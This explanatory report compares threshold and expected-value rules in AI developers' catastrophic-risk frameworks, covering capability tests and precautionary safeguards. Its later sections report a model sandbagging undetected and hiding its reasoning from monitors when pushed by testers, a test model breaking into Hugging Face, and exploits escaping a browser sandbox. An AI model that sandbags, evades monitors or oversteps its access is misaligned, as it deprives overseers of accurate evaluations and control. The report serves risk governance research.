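# Expected-value rules and threshold rules in AI developers' catastrophic risk policies

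## Two ways to decide whether a dangerous AI model may go ahead

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include attacks with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over an AI system. The frameworks help determine whether the developer may train a model, use it internally or release it to customers, or must wait.

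Under an expected-value rule, the developer weighs the probable benefits of going ahead with a dangerous model against the probable harms and proceeds if the benefits outweigh the harms. Under a threshold rule, the developer sets a limit in advance, and a model that crosses it may not proceed without stronger safeguards, however useful it would be. Most frameworks in force in 2026 rely on thresholds. Several also leave room for considering benefits, and since February 2026 the policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has called for an explicit determination of whether the benefits justify the risks. A developer whose policy uses the word "threshold" has therefore not necessarily rejected expected-value reasoning.

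### The decision and the Seoul commitments

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call choices such as starting a large training run or releasing a model "go/no-go decisions". They argue that much of the danger could come from a small number of these decisions, and that a company that goes ahead necessarily accepts some risk. They give the example of a release that adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon by following the system's instructions.

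Developers face this choice more than once for the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate measures for research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and external deployment. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed an even earlier checkpoint, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Outsiders know least about internal deployment. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that companies have become more open about releases but not about internal use, although the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

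A developer can also choose to wait. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was holding back its newest model while researchers developed new protections. News reports differ on which stage was delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general release, whereas Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a delay in training. The difference matters because a company that postpones only the release can keep using the model internally.

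Most frameworks grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced the commitments as a first agreement of its kind. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. According to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. It would develop or deploy a model further only if it judged that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, would stay below those thresholds. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system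 at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below them.

In form this is a threshold rule, and nothing in the clauses on thresholds allows benefits to offset a breach. But the commitments are voluntary and largely let signatories decide what their thresholds are. A company may define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. It must explain how it chose the threshold, and it should seek input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

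METR, a research nonprofit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 has since made part of the practice compulsory. It requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

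### The rules in formulas

Under an expected-value rule, a developer chooses the option with the highest sum of outcome values, each multiplied by its probability. For an option *a* with possible outcomes 1 to *n*,

EV(*a*) = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *pₙvₙ*

where each *v* is the value of an outcome and each *p* is the probability of that outcome if the developer takes option *a*. Suppose that a release brings a benefit *B* and also carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs *C*. If holding the model back counts as zero, the rule reduces to

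release if *B* − *pC* > 0, that is, if *p* < *B*/*C*.

The ratio *B*/*C* is the break-even probability. It rises with the benefit and falls as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

Under a threshold rule, a measured quantity that crosses a preset line settles what the developer must do, whatever the benefits. Writing *m* for the measured quantity and *T* for the line,

if *m* < *T*, go ahead; if *m* ≥ *T*, apply the required safeguards or stop.

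*B* does not appear, and whether probability appears depends on what *m* stands for. With a capability threshold, *m* is something the model can do. OpenAI applied this kind of rule in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that finding alone required stronger safeguards. With a risk threshold, *m* is an estimate of the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite a well-known example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

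A third rule combines the two. The developer looks for the most beneficial option, but only among those that keep the probability of catastrophe at or below a limit *L*:

choose *a* to maximise *B*(*a*), subject to *p*(*a*) ≤ *L*.

Optimisation theorists call this a chance constraint. Unlike a bare threshold, it ranks the permitted options. If two ways of releasing a model both fall under the limit, a threshold rule allows either, but a developer following the mixed rule chooses the one with the greater benefit.

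### One release under each rule

Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 100, in arbitrary units, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100,000. The release breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 100/100,000, or 0.1%. Suppose the developer also sets a limit of 0.01% on that probability. A model with a 0.05% probability of catastrophe has an expected loss of 50, so its release has an expected value of +50 and passes the expected-value rule. It fails the threshold rule because its probability of catastrophe is five times the limit.

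If the catastrophe is a hundred times worse, with a loss of 10,000,000, and everything else stays the same, the break-even probability drops to 0.001%. A model with a 0.005% probability of catastrophe is well within the limit, but its expected loss is 500, five times the benefit.

| Cost of catastrophe | Break-even probability | Model's probability | Expected value of release | Expected-value rule | Limit of 0.01% |
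|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | +50 | pass | fail |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% | −400 | fail | pass |

Neither rule is always stricter. The limit is stricter when *L* is smaller than *B*/*C*, and the expected-value rule is stricter when *L* is larger. The two disagree only about models whose probability of catastrophe lies between those two numbers. If the limit stays at 0.01% however bad the catastrophe becomes, then at some severity it will allow a model that an expected-value calculation would stop. People often assume that a threshold is the more cautious choice, and for moderate stakes that may be right.

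The simple form of the mixed rule has the same weakness. Only *B* counts within the limit, so a developer following the rule would release the second model. A stricter version keeps the limit but maximises *B* − *pC* instead of *B*. It would block both models in the table, because a release has to pass both tests.

So far the only alternative to release has been to do nothing, which is unrealistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the size of the risk. The formulas can account for this by assigning a probability of catastrophe to each option rather than to the model. Suppose that, for the first model, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100,000, and six weeks of work on safeguards would cut its probability from 0.05%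 to 0.009% while reducing the benefit from 100 to 90. Waiting then has an expected value of 90 − 9 = 81, compared with 50 for releasing at once. A developer that maximises expected value would therefore wait, and so would one bound by the limit.

Their agreement depends on delay doing little to reduce the benefit. If the same six weeks cut the benefit to 20, waiting is worth only 11, and the expected-value rule favours immediate release, which the limit still rules out. Much of the practical disagreement between the two rules is about this case, in which a developer believes that waiting would lose a lot of the benefit and must decide whether that belief may affect the decision.

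### Four questions to put to any framework

Developers' frameworks seldom contain formulas, and their wording can make it hard to tell which rule a developer is following. It helps to ask what the developer measures, whether the likelihood of harm and the model's benefits count in the decision, and who may override the result.

A threshold could be set on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. It could also be set on capabilities, which are closer to danger but harder to test, or on risk itself, which is what matters but is very hard to estimate. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, calls capability thresholds the most common type and an effective compromise. It also describes outcome-based thresholds, where a developer starts from an intolerable outcome and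 tests whether the model would uniquely enable someone to bring it about. There is wide agreement that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, a view held by the experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025).

Even capability thresholds can be ambiguous about what to measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points to thresholds that do not specify whether the test concerns the model alone or the model as used by a person, or whether that person is a novice or an expert. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers also tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, with no stated method for judging the total. Two independent risks of 0.008% each would pass a limit of 0.01% separately, but their combined risk of about 0.016% would exceed it.

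An expected-value rule requires an estimate of how likely harm is, which a threshold rule can omit. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how probable the harm was. They argue that this can make a threshold too strict, because malicious actors may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. They still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds, which take probability into account, to help set them. The probability of harm is difficult to estimate because there is little data on past incidents and the ways AI systems fail are poorly understood, and a company whose release depends on a low estimate has a reason to produce one. Any stated probability must also specify a period. For example,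 a limit on harm within twelve months would miss a weapons project that takes several years.

A developer may weigh benefits when a particular model reaches the threshold, which a pure threshold rule forbids, or earlier, when it chooses where to set the threshold. Koessler and colleagues think that benefits should always count at the earlier point, with greater benefits justifying a less strict threshold. In the worked example, a developer who expected a benefit of 100, and a loss of 100,000 if a catastrophe occurred, could set its limit on the probability of catastrophe at exactly 0.1%. Its threshold rule would then produce the same decisions as the expected-value rule until the size of the benefit or the loss changed. A framework that doesn't mention benefits may therefore still rest on a cost-benefit calculation that the developer made beforehand and did not publish.

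Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds that determine a decision from thresholds that only inform it. They favour using risk thresholds only to inform decisions while risk estimates remain unreliable. Crossing one might oblige the company to run further tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who could hold a veto. The company would still consider other factors, including whether a competitor was about to release a similar model. The experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* did not agree on what measures companies should take after a breach.

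Under the Seoul commitments, each signatory company judges for itself whether residual risk is below its thresholds, and it may later revise its approach if it publishes its reasons. A company can therefore avoid an inconvenient result by changing the rule as well as by breaking it. The commitments contain one check on this, a provision that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Amodei's condition for prolonging Anthropic's delay, as Johnson quotes it, was that the company might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This commits the company to use its judgment but sets no threshold that an outsider could check.

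## How capability thresholds work

A developer sets a capability threshold by working backwards from a catastrophe it wants to prevent. It works out how someone could use a model to cause the catastrophe and what the model would have to be able to do, then sets the threshold at that level of ability. It tests new models against the threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards, staff review the residual risk, and executives decide whether to go ahead.

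OpenAI, Google and Meta all follow this sequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a policy formerly called the Frontier AI Framework. OpenAI's framework is more than a year old. In a May document about new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach. By August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wanted a broader approach and planned to revise the framework. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models OpenAI launched in November, still uses the framework's two levels, High and Critical.

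### From a catastrophe to a line on ability

A developer must decide which risks need a threshold before setting one. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. The company must be able to identify a plausible causal path to severe harm and build tests that closely track the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it on the same scale or as cheaply with the tools available around 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

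Meta applies nearly the same criteria. It has no separate criterion for measurability, but it must be able to simulate the threat. Such a requirement can exclude a grave danger because nobody knows how to test for it. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a category for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

Meta describes the next step in the most detail. One of its catastrophic outcomes is the spread of high-impact biological or chemical weapons to skilled attackers. In one threat scenario, a well-resourced group obtains a biological or chemical agent and scales up production, and the enabling ability is doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant specialty. In a cyberattack scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software much faster or at much lower cost than a team of experts, who would need a month or more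 to find those flaws.

Google sets its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels, lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. So far these cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

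OpenAI has two capability thresholds in each risk area. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human help |
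| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

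Meta sorts models into tiers according to how much they could contribute to a threat scenario. A model is High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one. It is Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" an attack and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned setting. Everything else is "moderate or lower". Meta calls these tiers risk thresholds, but in practice they are capability thresholds, because staff place a model in one by judging how much help it could give, without estimating how likely an attack is. Meta assigns the tier before it applies safeguards, yet a model that could uniquely enable an attack can stay out of the Critical tier if Meta believes that safeguards would work.

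### Testing a model against the line

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these with "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would do the same. OpenAI still treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

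OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not the score alone. The *m* in the formula for a threshold rule is therefore a committee's opinion about a model's ability, informed by measurements. The committee can make fine distinctions between models. OpenAI launched two GPT-6.2 models on the same day in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), it rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only the stronger one reached High for self-improvement.

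Google adds "alert thresholds", which are designed to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level. If the model is still far from that level and its risks remain acceptable, Google may reset the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets staff move the threshold after seeing the result. Google runs the full assessment before the first external release of a new model. A later version needs another one only if it is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

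Meta has no fixed set of tests. When a model does well at a related skill, Meta gives it more specialised tests. For example, a model that codes well enough would normally go through cybersecurity tests. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the tier.

### What the developer must do next

If a model is below every capability threshold, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the scenarios. Meta likewise considers a model in its lowest tier safe for broad deployment without safeguards against the listed scenarios, though it may add some as a precaution. Both judgments therefore depend heavily on tests that find no dangerous capability.

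Once a model crosses a threshold, the companies' policies differ most on whether development may continue. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High threshold, and during development for one that reaches Critical. In all three areas, its framework calls for halting further development at Critical until the company has specified what adequate protection would be. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when it announced the revision in August 2026, it already had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level.

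Google has no equivalent halt. If a model reaches a capability level for misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external release. If it reaches a level for AI research, Google also requires them for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. In both cases Google must still protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, against theft. Meta would continue developing a Critical model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to the lowest tier, although the tier summary in the same document requires only that risks be "within acceptable levels". For Critical models, Meta also limits its promise of tighter security to what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a limit it does not place on the High tier.

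To review residual risk, OpenAI's staff next write a report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase the framework neither defines nor puts a number on. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the document isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards mostly leave out the level of assurance. OpenAI's promise to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard partly answers this objection, but these thresholds don't set a limit on the risk that remains when all the safeguards are working together.

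Whether a safeguard is sufficient depends on its test results, who is likely to try to get around it, and what they could do with the answers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would still have about a 36% chance of getting through at least once, unless another safeguard, such as a filter or an account ban, intervened.

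When a model is at a critical level, Google bases the review on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about the risk. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases for AI training an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

Executives make the final decision. At OpenAI, the leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve the model, ask for more testing or demand more safeguards. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company has to produce and review safeguards, however useful the model is, but executives then use their judgment to decide whether it goes ahead.

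### xAI's limits on test scores

xAI, which develops the Grok models, tried to reduce the role of judgment. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it set numerical limits on how a model may behave in tests. To be fit for deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

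xAI's limits apply to what a model does with safeguards in place, while OpenAI, Google and Meta ask what it could do without them. A model that knew how to make a dangerous pathogen could therefore meet xAI's limits by refusing to explain how. This approach has some logic, since a reliable refusal prevents harm, and an outsider with access to the model and the test questions could check the score.

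xAI made its thresholds more precise by measuring things less directly related to catastrophe. An average refusal rate is little evidence of whether a model would keep refusing an attacker who rephrases the same question. The limit on dishonesty is even harder to defend as protection against losing control of an AI system. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass, and it is hard to see why 50% should separate a tolerable risk from an intolerable one.

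### The four frameworks compared

| Developer | What does it measure? | Does the likelihood of harm count? | Do benefits count? | Who may override the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | What a model could help people do, or do alone | Not at the threshold, but in the review of safeguards | Not among the listed grounds for judging safeguards | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee |
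| Google | The minimum abilities needed for severe harm | Not at the threshold, but past incidents count in the review of misuse | In some decisions above the threshold | Google's internal governance function |
| Meta | How much a model could contribute to a threat scenario | Not when staff assign a tier; reported incidents inform the later review | Not in the tiers, though other factors may affect the final decision | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
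| xAI (August 2025) | How often a model gives forbidden or dishonest answers | Only the likelihood of a bad answer in a test | Not in the numerical limits | xAI itself |

### Where likelihood drops out

A threshold records what a model could enable, not how often anyone would try. Suppose that people make *n* serious attempts at a catastrophic attack each year, and that each succeeds with probability *q*₀ without the model and *q*₁ with it. If the model does not change the number of attempts, it adds

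*n* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

expected catastrophes a year. A capability test is about the term in brackets, the extra chance of success. It contains no information about *n*.

Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempt to cause a catastrophe succeeds from 1% to 5%. With one attempt a century, the model adds 0.0004 expected catastrophes a year. With two attempts a year, it adds 0.08, which is 200 times as many. The model's test result and the safeguards required at the threshold are the same in both cases.

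OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns whether a model can give a novice meaningful help. OpenAI associates this threshold with a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. Predicting that increase requires an assumption about how many novices want to carry out an attack and would fail without the help. The threshold doesn't include that assumption, and neither do the criteria for tracking a capability, since a causal path can be plausible without being likely.

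Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, as Koessler and colleagues warned, but it can also make one too lax. Suppose people attempt a certain kind of attack fifty times a year, and a model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, too little to count as meaningful help. The model adds 0.1 expected catastrophes a year, more than the model in the previous example did with two attempts a year. A company that tests only for large increases in ability would judge it to be below the threshold. This matters more for cyberattacks, which people attempt constantly, than for biological weapons.

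Developers have a reasonable case for leaving *n* out at this stage. A developer can test its own model, but it knows little about the intentions of terrorists. Those intentions can also change after release, when the developer can't take back any weights it has published. Ignoring *n* means that a lack of known plots does not excuse a developer from building safeguards.

The developer considers likelihood again when it reviews the residual risk. For misuse, Google considers the "historical incidence and severity of related events", so a long record without attacks can count in a model's favour. For the dangers of automated AI research, Google's list includes the severity of related events and the model's own tendencies but not historical incidence, presumably because there is little history to count. Where that history is lacking, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow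 if an AI system stopped performing as intended and humans could not regain control. This assumption may be prudent, but it is a judgment about probability that capability tests could not establish.

### Is ability easier to measure than risk?

The usual defence of capability thresholds is that developers can measure a model's abilities but not the risk it poses. A tester can give a model the same hundred problems today and next month, but nobody can observe the yearly rate of attacks with AI-designed pathogens.

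The frameworks do not define their thresholds as test scores. To find out whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", a developer would ideally ask two groups to make a weapon, one using the model and the other using only the tools available in 2021. Nobody can run that experiment in full. OpenAI instead tests for sensitive information across five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and for the ability to use relevant tools, such as ordering materials online. It calls its automated tests proxies for the threshold. Their scores are an indirect measure of a model's ability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

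The most familiar errors also tend to be underestimates. A test shows what a model did with the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave it, and someone else may get more out of it. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company's monitoring was not running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

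Companies also have a reason to accept low estimates, because safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. It now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is also a capability threshold, but it is defined by an existing model. Staff only have to judge whether a new model is as capable as one they already know, which is much easier than working out the most it could do in an attacker's hands.

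The case for capability thresholds is strongest when a model is far below the threshold. If the model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, a developer can be fairly confident that it lacks the dangerous capability, without having to predict how terrorists would behave. Near the threshold, the finding depends on expert judgment about incomplete evidence, as a risk estimate does. Setting the threshold also requires a judgment about risk. OpenAI sets its thresholds where capabilities lead to a "meaningful increase in risk", which depends on how capabilities turn into harm.

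### When tests saturate or a model recognises them

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is more capable. This happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The result was also hard to interpret because OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the possibility that a model has seen a test's material in training.

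OpenAI then built a fresh version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. The flaws were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Finally, experts directed it at a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

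OpenAI concluded from all this that Astra had reached the Critical level. The conclusion looks sound, but it required judgment and did not follow directly from a score. One route to Critical requires working attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to decide that success on those would carry over to other systems.

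Benchmark saturation makes it harder to show that a model is below a threshold than to show that it has crossed one. Under OpenAI's procedure, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below a threshold if its automated scores stay under preset marks. Once every new model exceeds those marks, the company must build harder tests, pay for expert studies of each model, or treat the model as dangerous without having shown that it is. To judge whether a model has reached a critical level for AI research, Google can also look at how much its own research has sped up, a measure that isn't limited by a benchmark's maximum score.

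A model that suspects it is being tested may also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning. It was also better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning revealed. Testers had told Astra to hide its ability, so these results are not evidence that it chose to do so. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and it did not hide enough of its hacking skill to avoid a Critical rating. But if a model can sandbag undetected, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than the same score would have been for an earlier model.

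Underestimating a model's ability matters most under the rule that a model below every threshold poses an acceptable risk, because a low score is then enough for approval. A test can underestimate ability if it is badly designed, if the model deliberately underperforms, or if attackers have better methods than the testers for drawing out what the model can do. A high score is more reliable, since a model cannot easily fake a working attack on a browser.

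Meta's thresholds include "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to work out that a test is under way and what it is for. Meta lists this among the abilities that could lead to a catastrophic outcome, in this case that Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment. However, Meta has to measure the ability with tests, which a sufficiently aware model may also recognise.

OpenAI's framework allows two responses to sandbagging. The company can find a testing method that overcomes it, or it can replace the observed score with a conservative upper bound on what the model might have scored had it tried. In the second case, OpenAI compares the threshold with the highest capability it has not ruled out, rather than with the capability the model has shown.

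## Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

A precautionary trigger is a rule that requires safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out, even before tests have shown that the danger exists. OpenAI uses one when it compares a threshold with the highest ability it has not ruled out. Two developers have acted because they could not rule out danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had shown to be necessary. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

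### Who has to prove what

An ordinary capability threshold does not settle what a developer should do when tests are inconclusive. After an inconclusive test, the developer must apply safeguards if the rule requires evidence that the model is safe, but not if it requires evidence that the model is dangerous. The burden of proof can therefore determine whether safeguards are required for a model near the threshold, though it makes no difference for one that is clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

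Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, as the company summarised it, a model needed stronger safeguards if it reached a capability threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. To keep the weaker safeguards, staff had to write a report making an "affirmative case" that the threshold was far enough away, according to a clause quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

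The phrase "sufficiently far" adds an early-warning margin, a gap between the level of ability at which a developer acts and the level at which it expects danger. The margin has to cover errors in testing as well as any progress that models make while the developer prepares. Suppose that the threshold is *T*, a test can underestimate ability by *e* points, ability grows by *g* points a month and safeguards take *k* months to build. The developer should start building when the measured score reaches

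*T* − *e* − *gk*.

If the threshold is a score of 90, tests may underestimate the score by 10 points, scores rise by 4 points a month and safeguards take five months to build, the developer should start building them at a score of 60. Google's alert thresholds serve the same purpose. A wider margin makes it less likely that a dangerous model is ready before its safeguards are, but the developer also pays for more safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

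### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models before Opus 4 had the baseline protections of ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger defences against the theft of model weights and measures to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use such weapons. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had activated these protections for Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

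Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 divides tests into two types. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, because a model that fails it probably lacks the dangerous ability. A rule-in test can show that a model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually require trials with people.

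In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources, while other groups also used a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In separate tests without human participants, the models had to work through the steps of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic set a lower threshold, below which it considered the risk acceptable or the ability absent, and a higher one that would indicate serious danger.

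| Test | Lower line | Upper line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score relative to the control group | 2.8 times | 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | 50% | 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | 50% | 80% | 72% | 63.5% |

In the planning trial, Opus 4 was below the lower line of 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That caution was reasonable, because the groups were too small to establish that the model was safely below the line. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of about 2.5, and each average had a stated margin of 13 percentage points. If both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, though such extremes are unlikely.

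Anthropic's handling of Sonnet 4 shows that "cannot rule out" was a judgment about all the evidence together rather than the result of a single test. Both of the model's virology scores were between the two lines, where Anthropic's procedure called for further evaluation. Anthropic still kept the model at ASL-2, relying on its weaker result in the planning trial and on Deloitte's experts, who found it clearly less capable than Opus 4.

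Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had already decided, after launching its previous model, Sonnet 3.7, to apply the protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established the need. It wanted to have them ready before they became compulsory, and to start finding and fixing their faults. Anthropic called the activation precautionary and provisional, and said that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. By the time of release, though, the policy's wording required the stronger safeguards, because Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, even though nobody had shown that the model had crossed it.

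The safeguards were a fairly small burden compared with withholding the model. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, and initially aimed them only at biological weapons. The classifiers blocked some legitimate requests and required what Anthropic called "moderate" extra computing power. The company could exempt vetted users, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

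The developer also needs to work out in advance how it will respond to a trigger of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a follow-up assessment to confirm that a model with ASL-3 safeguards needed nothing stronger, and Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4. If it had been unable to do so, the policy would have offered little guidance, because Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

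### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High for cybersecurity. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

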